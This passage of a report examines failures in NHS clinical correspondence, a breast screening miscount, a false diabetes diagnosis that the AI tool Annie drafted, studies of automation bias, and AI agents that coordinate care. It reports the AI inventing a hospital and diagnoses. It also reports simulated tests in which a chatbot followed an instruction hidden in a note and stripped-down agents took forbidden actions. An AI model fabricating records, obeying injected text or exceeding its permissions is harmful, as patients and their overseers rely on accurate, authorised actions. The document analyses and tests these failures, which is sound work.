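In May 2015, NHS England told practices to return misdirected letters to the sender instead of forwarding them to a support office. Its contract with Capita, which began taking over the offices that September, therefore did not include redirecting letters. But some practices, about 5% by Stevens's estimate, kept sending letters to the offices. From spring 2016, Capita stored these letters without processing them.

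The National Audit Office's *Investigation into clinical correspondence handling in the NHS* (2018) found that Capita told a member of NHS England's staff about the problem in May 2016. Capita formally reported an estimated 580,000 "clinical notes" that October, but many turned out not to be clinical correspondence.

A medical director at NHS England examined three of several hundred boxes and concluded that the risk was low. The director reasoned that a practice would not ignore a letter about a serious condition just because the patient had left, and that patients who expected further care would contact their doctor. Capita asked for instructions in November, January and March, but NHS England gave none.

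In October 2017, NHS England told MPs that it had found 162,000 more items, including 12,000 from NHS SBS. That figure covered only items that needed further checks, and the full count a month later was 373,868. Clinicians reviewed 361,865 of these and marked 1,811 as high priority, or about one in 200. The medical director was right about most of the letters, but the low average risk did not protect a patient whose urgent result was among them.

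NHS England expected the review to cost £2.4 million, and this time it paid practices only after they had done the work. Capita was still receiving 5,000 to 10,000 misdirected letters a month. It took over redirecting them in May 2018, according to Pulse Today.

This second backlog fits the definition of an accountability gap better than the first, because Capita had the letters but no duty to forward them, while some practices believed they had passed on that responsibility. In the first backlog, NHS SBS had both a duty to forward most of its letters and the means to do so. NHS England could have closed the gap in the second by answering Capita's requests.

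### What a performance measure would have changed

NHS SBS counted its backlog several times, but its contracts did not require it to report the counts, so they did not reach anyone outside the company who could impose consequences. NHS England inherited the contracts in 2013, never reviewed them and did not notice that they contained no performance measure for redirecting letters.

Neilson told MPs that the company had discussed its targets with three groups of trusts and local clinicians, and that none had seen redirecting letters as more than a kind of filing. The company's internal investigation found that staff gave the letters lower priority because there was no target for them. Targets for other tasks may therefore have made the neglect worse.

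Useful measures would have been the number of letters received compared with the number forwarded, and the age of the oldest letter still waiting. The average forwarding time would have been less informative because it excludes letters that nobody forwarded.

A service can also meet a high percentage target while failing to send thousands of letters. Capita disclosed that it had failed to send 3,591 items of cervical screening correspondence in 2017 because staff had not properly followed the process for uploading and checking data files. The service sends more than nine million items a year, so it could have met a 99.9% target despite this failure.

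An AI coordinator could improve on NHS SBS because it could log every letter as it arrives and would not have to wait for spare staff. It could still accumulate letters that it cannot match to a practice, much as the veterans' record system did with orders. If the AI vendor's contract counts only the messages sent, nobody at the practice may learn of the unsent letters.

A customer may also need the right to inspect the records. NHS SBS disputed NHS England's right to commission its own review, and NHS England's auditors never got all the papers they wanted. NHS SBS denied being obstructive. The National Audit Office used its statutory powers, which a family practice would not have, to obtain the company's internal audit reports from the two public bodies.

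### The breast screening announcement

England invites women for breast screening every three years, roughly between the ages of 50 and 70. On 2 May 2018, Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation since 2009. His advisers had told him the cause was a problem with a computer algorithm. Seven months later, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the advisers had misunderstood what had happened.

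The algorithm was part of AgeX, a trial that tests whether to extend screening to women from 47 to 73. For each local group of women, it randomly chose whether to include some who were younger than the usual range or some who were older. For most women around 70, it was therefore deciding whether to offer an invitation that the ordinary programme did not include. But when officials at Public Health England, the agency that supported the programme, looked at these invitations, the algorithm seemed to be removing women who were due for screening.

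### Two meanings of "up to 70"

The confusion was about the age at which routine invitations should stop. Since the late 1980s, most screening units had selected women by year of birth. They sent the last invitation in the year a woman turned 68, 69 or 70, depending on when her practice's turn came. Under a new national specification in November 2013, units were to invite women every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71".

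Consider a woman born on 15 October 1946, whose practice comes up for screening every third March.

| Screening round | Her age | Age she turns that year | Invited under the year-of-birth rule? | Invited under the 2013 specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 49 | 50 | Yes, for the first time | Not yet in force |
| March 2014 | 67 | 68 | Yes, for the seventh and last time | Not yet in force |
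| March 2017 | 70 | 71 | No | Yes |

Under the year-of-birth rule, this woman has had all seven of her invitations by 2014, but under the specification she should get another by March 2017 because she does not turn 71 until October. The standard letter followed the older practice and told women that they would not automatically get another invitation if they would be 70 or over in three years.

If a woman's practice took part in AgeX, she had an even chance of an invitation in 2017 anyway. If the algorithm assigned her group to include younger women instead, her record would show that it had excluded her. She would look like a victim of a software fault, even though the software had worked as designed.

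The difference did not affect every woman. A woman first invited at 52 would normally get her last invitation at 70, and she would not get another under either rule.

### How many women missed an invitation

The official figures changed as the organisations examined more data.

| Figure | What it represented |
|---|---|
| About 206,000 | Public Health England's estimate in March 2018, from about 30% of screening centres |
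| 450,000 | The highest possible number, announced in May, which included women who had moved or died |
| 195,565 | The revised number after the announcement |
| About 122,000 | The number after further investigation, all of whom were offered another screening |
| About 5,000 | Women who, according to the review, should have had an invitation over the nine years but did not |

About 117,000 of the roughly 196,000 women were on the list only because units had not followed the 2013 specification. The list also went back to 2009, so around half the women could not have missed an invitation under a document that took effect in 2014.

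The Independent Breast Screening Review attributed the 5,000 real omissions mainly to mistakes in using complicated systems. Staff had to enter the same details in two programs, and only the entries in the second determined who got an invitation. Women could also miss a screening when they changed practice or their unit ran late. A woman due for her last screening at 70 might turn 71 before she was invited, and the system would then leave her out.

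Scotland had a similar problem with delays. The explanation in the English announcement was mistaken, but it led Scotland's screening service to run an audit, which found that 1,762 women had not received their final invitation.

The announcement also distressed many women, who worried that they had an undetected cancer or that an earlier screening would have spared them harsher treatment. Screening units heard the news on the same day as the public, so they had no time to prepare.

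### Who owned the rule

Whether most of these women missed a screening they were due depends on which rule applied. The review concluded that "there was no incident" if the 2013 specification neither changed policy nor created a legitimate expectation of another screening. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018), published the same day, still described a failure to offer over 120,000 women their final screening. Both found that the rules did not match, and neither found evidence that anyone had meant to change the policy.

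Three organisations shared responsibility for the programme. The Department of Health set the policy, NHS England paid for the service, and Public Health England provided advice, software and quality checks. None of them could explain how the November 2013 specification was approved. Public Health England said the department had led the drafting, with help from cancer screening staff who had transferred to the agency in April 2013. NHS England put the specification in its contracts with screening units but did not enforce it.

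The national performance measures did not reveal the problem either. One referred to women "aged 53 to 70" without stating whether this meant up to the 70th birthday or the day before the 71st. Unlike the NHS SBS contracts, the screening programme had a measure, but it was too vague to show which women should have been invited.

Divided ownership also made it hard to act on warnings about the software. In 2009, Temenos, which then maintained the main screening program, questioned which date the AgeX algorithm used to work out women's ages. The government official in charge of the program told Temenos to keep the date, although units were known to enter it in different ways. This fault was separate from the dispute over the specification, and it later excluded a small number of women aged 69 who were due for screening.

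In March 2017, a screening unit noticed that the software used only the year of birth and asked Hitachi, which had taken over its maintenance, to make it use the full date. Hitachi investigated and correctly replied that the software was selecting women as designed. The reply did not settle whether the design matched national policy, which was not for Hitachi to decide.

Independent providers that share an AI coordinator could face the same difficulty. In the lung-nodule example, suppose the hospital's report asks for an appointment "soon". The family practice takes this to mean within two weeks, while the lung clinic allows six. If the coordinator books a visit for five weeks later, it has made an error under the practice's rule but not the clinic's. Investigators could describe exactly what the coordinator did and still be unable to say who was at fault, unless the two providers had agreed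 on a deadline and on who could change it.

The screening software applied a fixed rule that the reviewers could find in its code. An AI coordinator built on a language model might interpret "soon" differently from one referral to the next. Its developer might then be unable to give even Hitachi's limited assurance that the system was working as designed.

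## A false diabetes diagnosis written by an AI tool in London

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes. An AI tool had drafted a summary for his family practice that included a false diagnosis of diabetes, and a member of staff had saved it to his record by mistake.

Nolan (2025) reported the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, an article for the business magazine Fortune. Unlike the veterans' queue or the undelivered letters, this case involves AI, and a person was checking the AI's work when the error happened. Many AI tools in healthcare depend on this kind of check.

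### The false entry

The UK company Anima Health makes the tool, called Annie. It drafts summaries of documents that a practice receives, such as hospital letters, and suggests codes, the standard labels for recording diagnoses. A staff member reviews the draft before filing it. Annie is a limited kind of AI coordinator because it carries information from a hospital into a practice's record but leaves the next steps to staff.

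The patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. An entry from around that time, marked as "generated by Annie AI", omitted the tonsillitis and described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from late the previous year, along with medicines and their doses. None of this was accurate, according to the patient and several other medical records that Fortune reviewed.

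The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with an invented postcode. Software could have rejected the entry by checking the hospital against a list of real ones, before anyone had to judge the medical content. This check would not have stopped a false diagnosis attributed to a real hospital.

The address resembles the filler text in a template or a demonstration. If the rest of the entry came from there too, Annie may have summarised that text rather than misread the hospital's letter, but this is only a guess. Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions, and neither the company nor the practice appears to have published an explanation since.

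### From the record to the invitation

Nolan presumes that the screening invitation was based on the false summary, but reports no confirmation from the screening service. The presumption is reasonable, since nobody has pointed to any other source for the diagnosis.

A false entry can also spread through other AI tools. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested a milder version of the problem by adding AI-written content to older hospital records. Later AI summaries carried over tentative diagnoses that the records did not support, and standard quality measures missed them. The added text was synthetic, so the study does not show how often this happens in real records.

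If the woman in the lung-nodule example had the same false entry in her record, an AI coordinator that used the record would send the lung clinic a referral listing probable heart disease and diabetes medicines. The clinic would have little reason to doubt a diagnosis from her own family practice, and might postpone a biopsy while it investigated her heart.

### Who could have caught it

| Who | What they had to go on | What happened |
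|---|---|---|
| Anima Health, through its software | The hospital's name, address and postcode | The draft went to a reviewer. |
| The reviewer, a "medical summariser" | The draft and, presumably, the hospital's letter | The reviewer spotted the mistake and worked on a corrected version, but saved the original. |
| The eye screening service | Presumably the diagnosis, without the letter behind it | The service invited him. |
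| The patient | His own medical history | He worried briefly, then decided the letter was an administrative error. |
| A nurse | The record, and the patient in the room | The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through the notes together. |

The hospital that treated his tonsillitis is missing from the table because it probably could not see what the practice had filed.

The nurse discovered the error partly by luck, because the patient already had a routine blood test booked for the day after he opened the letter. Without that appointment, he might have ignored the invitation, and the false entry could have stayed in his record until a doctor relied on it.

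His age probably also made the error easier to notice, because type 2 diabetes and angina are surprising in a healthy man in his twenties but would look ordinary in a 70-year-old's record. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not know there was a problem.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England about AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. The watchdog found that patients are often the ones who notice the mistakes. One patient was told of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after a scribe dropped "null" from the result "null demyelination". That error is much harder to spot than a hospital in Health City because the result still makes sense without the missing word.

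### One slip or a predictable one

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said the reviewer became distracted and accidentally saved the wrong version. He added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a human must review every document before filing it.

The NHS employee saw it differently. Such mistakes were "fairly inevitable", the employee said, if the AI system produced completely inaccurate summaries.

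The two accounts are compatible. Suppose that a practice files 2,000 documents a month, that 1% of the drafts are badly wrong, and that reviewers stop 95% of the bad ones. The number that still reach a patient's record each month is:

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1

The practice could predict about twelve of these entries a year, even though each would look like one person's isolated mistake. If reviewers stopped 99% of bad drafts, there would be one entry every five months. If the developer instead cut bad drafts to one in 1,000, there would be one every ten months, without anyone working more carefully.

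The real rates for Annie are unknown, and entries as false as this one are probably rare. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries but labelled only one a hallucination. Noble may therefore be right that the practice had seen nothing like it before, but his explanation leaves out why the draft was so wrong.

### Automation bias

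Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Automation bias does not explain the London case, because the reviewer noticed the mistake, but several recent experiments suggest that clinicians often do not notice an AI tool's mistakes.

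In 2025, researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice.

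The 73.3% presumably averages all six cases, which would understate the effect. If the physicians matched the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they must have scored about 62% on the three with planted errors.

Experience can help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. They randomly assigned deliberately wrong estimates to some of the cases. The table shows how often the trainees recommended the right next step.

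| Trainees | Correct AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5, after a breast-imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience protected radiologists much less in an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In that study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have built their trust. The trainees read reports instead of images and had no such run of good advice.

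A reviewer may also fail to notice that a reliable tool has become less accurate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system was 96% accurate. Its advice was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

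Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer in the last block would have scored 100%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Real systems seldom fail this quickly or completely, so a gradual decline might be even harder to notice.

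In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI system, which means they sometimes rejected good advice. A reviewer told only to be more sceptical of a tool could make its output worse.

### Changing how people review

One possible remedy is for reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to do this, and it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who judged first did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The order may matter only for some tasks.

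A reviewer using Annie could read the hospital's letter before opening the draft. This seems worth testing, although it would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

Showing the source of a claim helps on average, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the system's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

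Physicians more often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the AI. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomise which answers came with convincing citations, so the questions in the two groups may also have differed.

Links from a draft summary to the hospital's letter could help reviewers in the same way. Checking whether a letter mentions diabetes is easier than judging whether a textbook passage settles a diagnosis, so a misleading source may be less of a danger here.

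### How much human review achieves

Reviewing AI drafts is still much safer than filing them unread. A review of AI scribes, *For the record*, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Clinicians also do not always follow bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts examining pathology samples gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, though it seemed to make the errors larger. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the 7% understates how often wrong advice swayed the experts.

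There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Their notes did not differ detectably from those of colleagues without the chatbot in diagnosis, treatment or anything else the researchers compared. The specialists therefore do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, but the comparison did not test whether they would have caught a false one.

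Even attentive reviewers may miss a large share of errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra findings may be false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in the result. But if even half are real, the clinicians missed more flawed notes than they found.

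### What class of device Annie is

According to Nolan, Annie is registered as a Class I device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages and examination lights. A clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before anyone acts on it or enters it in a patient's record. It is unclear whether the medical summariser in London was a clinician.

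Anima's own pages give Class I status to other products, including an online system that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them where to seek care. Anima (2025) also described its AI scribe as a Class I device in a post published a month before Nolan's story. NHS guidance required at least that class for scribes that summarise.

Under UK rules, a tool may belong in Class IIa, which has stricter controls, if clinicians rely on its output to make decisions about care. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that most devices in common use were in Class I, and that some companies were "scrambling" to move to Class IIa because their devices should be there. Anima Health was seeking Class IIa registration at the time.

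The change has been slow. TORTUS, which develops a competing scribe, announced in *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026) that in June 2026 it had become the first in its field to obtain the higher certification. The rules may also change, since the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a new framework that September.

Stricter controls might have led Anima Health to find the fault that produced the false entry, but they would not necessarily have stopped a distracted person from saving the wrong version.

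### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, to the detriment of the nearest human operator.

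One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's design had given them the wrong information, and managers had ignored a recurring fault.

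Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Elish argues that the certification rules left only the pilots to blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failure in the interaction between pilot and autopilot does not count as a fault in the machine.

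Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians saw an error message indicating that the machine had not delivered the dose, so they delivered it again. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was also patients' reports of pain.

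### Whether the reviewer in London was one

The official explanation fits Elish's description well. Noble attributed the incident to the reviewer and described Anima as an approved system that improves safety and efficiency. He did not explain the invented hospital or the false diagnoses. The Class I rule has much the same effect as the autopilot's certification. If a human must approve every draft, any false entry in a patient's record counts as a failure of review, however bad the draft was.

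The reviewer's position fits less well. They could see the error, which the Therac-25 technicians could not, and they understood what was wrong, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. They also had the authority to correct it and had started doing so. Saving the wrong version was a mistake, and it is fair to count it among the causes.

The reviewer did not control the quality of the draft, the design of the save function or, probably, the number of documents waiting. The blame was also light compared with that in Elish's cases. Nobody named the reviewer publicly, Nolan reports no disciplinary action, and the headline was about the AI tool. Legal responsibility for any harm to the patient would be a separate question.

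The term therefore describes the NHS's account of the incident better than the reviewer's actual role. A firmer judgement would require knowing how often Annie's drafts needed correction, how much time staff had to check each one, and why someone who had corrected a draft could still save the original.

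## AI agents that arrange care between organisations

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several stages by using other software, such as an appointment diary or a patient's record. Annie, the AI tool in London, drafted a summary and left the next step to staff, but an agent can take that step itself. By late 2026, specialty practices were using agents to process referrals, health systems were using them to answer the phone, and some patients had agents that could book visits for them.

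There is much less evidence about how well these agents coordinate care. One detailed design for keeping them accountable has passed only simulated tests, with no patients and no language model. In an independent benchmark from spring 2026, the best model completed fewer than half of its tasks in patients' records.

### Agents that clinics and health systems hire

Assort Health sells specialty practices an agent that handles incoming referrals. *Assort Health Launches AI Agent to Automate End-to-End Referral Conversion* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agent processes faxes, scanned documents, record feeds and phone calls, contacts the patient, and books a visit directly in the practice's record. It passes complex cases to staff with the original documents. It can also choose a different specialist from the one the referring doctor named, and the company says the agent finds a better match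 for half of all referrals.

The agent notifies the referring doctor when a visit is booked, when it has taken place, or when the patient turns out to be ineligible. Many family doctors get less feedback today. But the agent does not notify the doctor when a patient never answers its messages. It also cannot report a referral lost in transit, because its work starts when the referral arrives.

Amazon Connect Health answers patients' calls to health systems. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that a caller can book a visit, request a prescription refill and ask about parking in one conversation. The agent connects to Epic, a widely used electronic record system, so that staff who take over a call can see what the patient has already said. Amazon says the agent gives no clinical advice and transfers callers who have an urgent concern, become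 frustrated or ask for a person. One early customer, Temple Health in Philadelphia, has mostly used it to verify callers' identities and is now adding prescriptions and other tasks.

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That could free nurses for patients who need them, but the figure does not show whether the agent recognised every call that needed a nurse.

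### Agents that work for patients

Zocdoc, a US company, opened its online booking platform to AI agents in October 2026. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that an agent must register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before it books or cancels a visit. Meta's AI product Muse can now book through Zocdoc and check some patients' insurance deductibles, according to *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* (Pennic, 2026). *Ferry Health Emerges from Stealth with $9M to Automate Patient Appointment Scheduling* (Pennic, 2026) describes Ferry Health, a start-up whose own assistant finds doctors and books visits.

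Such an agent could help people who now chase referrals themselves, such as the man who described himself as the "hub" of his wife's care. It could help even more when the patient is too ill or confused to make the calls. But it needs accurate information from the clinics. In *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?*, Zocdoc's chief executive, Kharraz (2026), argues that an agent can recommend a dermatologist but cannot by itself confirm that the doctor takes the patient's insurance or is free on Thursday morning.

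Kharraz is promoting a service that supplies this information, but the difficulty is real. Google's *Learn about Healthcare appointment availability*, a help page for an ordinary booking feature, warns that the listed times may be up to two hours out of date. The booking partner, not Google, sends the confirmation. An agent relying on similar listings could offer a patient an appointment that someone else had already booked.

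Payment could also affect which clinic an agent chooses. Providers pay Zocdoc a fee for new patients, and Kharraz says some companies whose agents use the platform can earn revenue too. He considers everyone's incentives aligned, which may be true for a routine visit. But in the lung-nodule example, the agent's developer might earn money by booking the woman with a new specialist, but not by following up with the clinic that already has her referral.

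Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, says health systems must either block patients' AI agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

| Type of agent | Who hires it | What it can read or change | Who finds out when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral agent, such as Assort Health's | The specialty practice | It reads incoming referrals and books visits in the practice's record. | The practice's staff, if the agent passes them the case. The referring doctor, if the patient is ineligible. |
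| Phone agent, such as Amazon's | The health system | It exchanges information with the health system's record and handles bookings and refill requests. | The staff who take over the call. |
| Patient's agent, such as one that uses Zocdoc | The patient | It searches the listed clinics and books or cancels visits. | Presumably the patient. The referring doctor may hear nothing. |

### A design for dementia care

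In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, Medda and Gong (2026) propose a way to control agents that work across several organisations. People with dementia who live at home may depend on family doctors, specialists, hospitals, pharmacies, social services and relatives. Medda and Gong cite a US survey of 88 such patients with fragmented care, in which 57% reported at least one coordination problem and 18% reported an adverse event that they attributed to poor coordination.

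The design divides the work between a language model, fixed software and people. The model interprets incoming information and proposes a next step. The fixed software uses written rules to decide whether the system may take that step. It checks permission and identity, rejects proposals based on an outdated record, and stops the same action from happening twice. People keep control of consent and clinical judgement.

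Medda and Gong illustrate this with a medication dispenser that has no record of a scheduled dose:

1. The system logs the missing record and looks up the care plan, any known faults in the device and any earlier replies.
2. The model proposes a response, such as a reminder. It may not conclude that the patient missed the dose, because she may have taken it elsewhere or the device may have failed.
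3. The fixed software checks whether the care plan and the patient's current consent allow the reminder. The system cannot change the medication.
4. The system sends the reminder and records whether anyone responds. If someone agrees to check on the patient, it records that person's name and a deadline.
5. The task closes when the system has evidence of the outcome it was waiting for. A report that the device is broken may explain the missing record without proving that she took the medicine.

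How much the system may do alone depends on the type of action.

| Class | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe and record | Log a routine event at home |
| A1 | Suggest or explain | Suggest a review of a change in sleep |
| A2 | Take a reversible step that the care plan already allows | Give a reminder the patient has agreed to |
| A3 | Act only after a named person approves | Share a summary with a professional |
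| A4 | Never act alone | Diagnose, change medication, restrain the patient or refuse a service |

The system has no tool for carrying out A4 actions, such as changing a prescription. This is a stronger safeguard than instructing the model not to take them, because the system cannot carry out a change that the model proposes by mistake. Emergencies follow routes that the care service has set in advance, and the model cannot downgrade an emergency.

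### Permission before usefulness

The fixed software tests each proposed action against four conditions. Each has the value 1 if the action passes and 0 if it fails, and the action can go ahead only if:

C × R × P × Q = 1

C stands for consent and purpose, R for the roles of the people involved, P for the action's class and any approval it needs, and Q for the quality of the data. A separate risk score must also fall within the range allowed for that action. The system then ranks the actions that remain by:

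B − λ_H H − λ_W W − λ_U U

B is the estimated benefit to care, H the potential harm, W the extra work for staff and U the uncertainty. The care service chooses the λ terms, which set how much each drawback counts.

Suppose phoning the patient's daughter would be the most useful step, but the patient has withdrawn consent for the call. C is 0, so the product is 0 and the call cannot happen, however high its benefit. If the system combined everything into one score, a large enough benefit could outweigh the missing consent.

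The software can only check what people have recorded, though. If the patient told a nurse that she no longer wanted her daughter involved, and the nurse did not update the record, the software would still treat the call as permitted.

### What the safety contracts require

A software contract is a rule, rather than a legal agreement, about what one component must supply before another may act. In this design, a proposal must include its evidence, purpose, recipient, expected outcome and expiry time, along with the version of the record it was based on. The contracts also specify what evidence is needed to close a task.

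Medda and Gong separate acknowledgement from completion. A community nurse who accepts a request to visit has taken on the task but has not yet done it. If nobody reports an outcome, the task stays open under a named owner with a deadline. A sender who passes a task to another service stays responsible for it until that service accepts it. Under this rule, the veterans' record system in Spokane could not have treated an order as settled until the clinic accepted it.

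When a tool fails, the system retries a limited number of times, then uses an approved alternative, passes the task to a named person, or stops. It treats the text of letters and notes as information, never as instructions, so a request in a letter to send records to a new address would not change whom it may contact.

### How Medda and Gong tested the design

The tests used 18 short scripted scenarios, each with one correct final state. In one, the patient has withdrawn consent for the system to contact a relative, and the system must refuse to contact them. In another, every service is unavailable, and the system must keep the task open.

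Medda and Gong compared the full design with two simpler programs. One mapped each event directly to a fixed action, and the other imitated a chatbot with no lasting memory or permission checks. They also removed the design's components one at a time.

| Version | Scenarios passed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 18 of 18 | None |
| Without the record of past events | 17 | It repeated an action when the same alert arrived twice. |
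| Without current consent and care plan | 16 | It made two contacts that it had no authority to make. |
| Without version checks | 16 | It accepted two outdated instructions. |
| Without permission checks | 13 | It took five forbidden actions. |
| Without the list of open tasks | 12 | It lost all six tasks that should have stayed open. |
| Without the record of outcomes | 12 | It could not confirm that any task was finished, and it reopened one that was. |
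| Event-to-action program | 2 | It had no record of consent, open tasks or outcomes. |
| Imitation chatbot | 1 | It also followed an instruction hidden in a note. |

Removing either the list of open tasks or the record of outcomes made the system fail more scenarios than removing the permission checks did, although the forbidden actions those checks block might do more harm. Testing only whether the system proposed a sensible action would miss most of these failures.

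The perfect score is weaker evidence because Medda and Gong built the scenarios from the same requirements as the design. They acknowledge that passing every scenario shows internal consistency, not coverage of real situations. The simpler programs were almost bound to fail because they lacked the functions that the scenarios tested.

The tests also used no language model. Each scenario included a prewritten proposed action, and simulated tools returned preset replies. The results therefore show that the fixed software followed its rules, but not whether a model would interpret a hospital letter correctly, whether staff would answer the system's requests or whether patients would be better off.

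Medda and Gong next want to run the system on anonymised or artificial messages without letting it act. They would then study it with patients, carers and staff, followed by a small pilot limited to suggestions and simple reversible steps. They do not assume that better coordination will keep people out of hospital. A review they cite found high-certainty evidence that case management, in which someone coordinates a patient's services, did not reduce hospital admissions among people with dementia.

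Applying the design to independent providers raises a further problem, because someone must set the deadlines and decide what happens when a service does not respond. A family practice could do this for its own staff but not for a separate lung clinic. If the clinic ignored a referral, the task would still stay open on the practice's list. That would be better than having no record of the failure, provided someone at the practice read the list.

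### Temporary teams of agents

Medda and Gong suggest that one responsible provider could hold the care plan and the rules. In *Internet of Agentic AI*, Yang and Zhu (2026) propose that agents owned by different institutions form a team for one task, without a central organisation. In their example, a small clinic's agent digitises a patient's forms, and an imaging centre's agent reads the scans. A specialist hospital's agent ranks possible diagnoses, and an insurance and pharmacy platform's agent checks coverage and drug interactions. A telehealth provider's agent explains the plan to the patient and schedules follow-up. The results then return to the clinic.

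The clinic's agent looks for partners close to it in the network and widens the search if necessary. A team qualifies if it has all the required skills and the payment for the task covers its members' costs. The method then picks the qualifying team that needs the least effort, where effort represents computing and similar work.

Yang and Zhu represent the quality of the final result by multiplying the reliability of each stage:

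O = α₁g₁(u₁) × α₂g₂(u₂) × … × α₅g₅(u₅)

Here u is the effort an agent puts in, g rises towards 1 as effort increases, and α is the stage's maximum reliability. The reliabilities multiply, as they did for the seven steps of a referral, but each stage now has a ceiling. If four stages are 95% reliable and the fifth cannot exceed 80%, the result is at most about 65%, and extra computing at the fifth stage cannot raise that limit.

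The way the method chooses teams is a concern for medical use because it selects for low effort and sets no minimum reliability, even though more effort makes a stage more reliable. It could choose a low-effort team over a much safer one that needs only slightly more effort. A clinic could add a minimum, but it would need trustworthy figures for how reliable other institutions' agents are.

Yang and Zhu tested the method only in simulation, where it found a suitable team of three in a random network of 40 nodes. They leave the question of how to assign responsibility within such a team to future work. A temporary team makes this question harder because, if the first agent misreads a form, the mistake might come to light months after the team has disbanded.

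### Assistants that serve one person at a time

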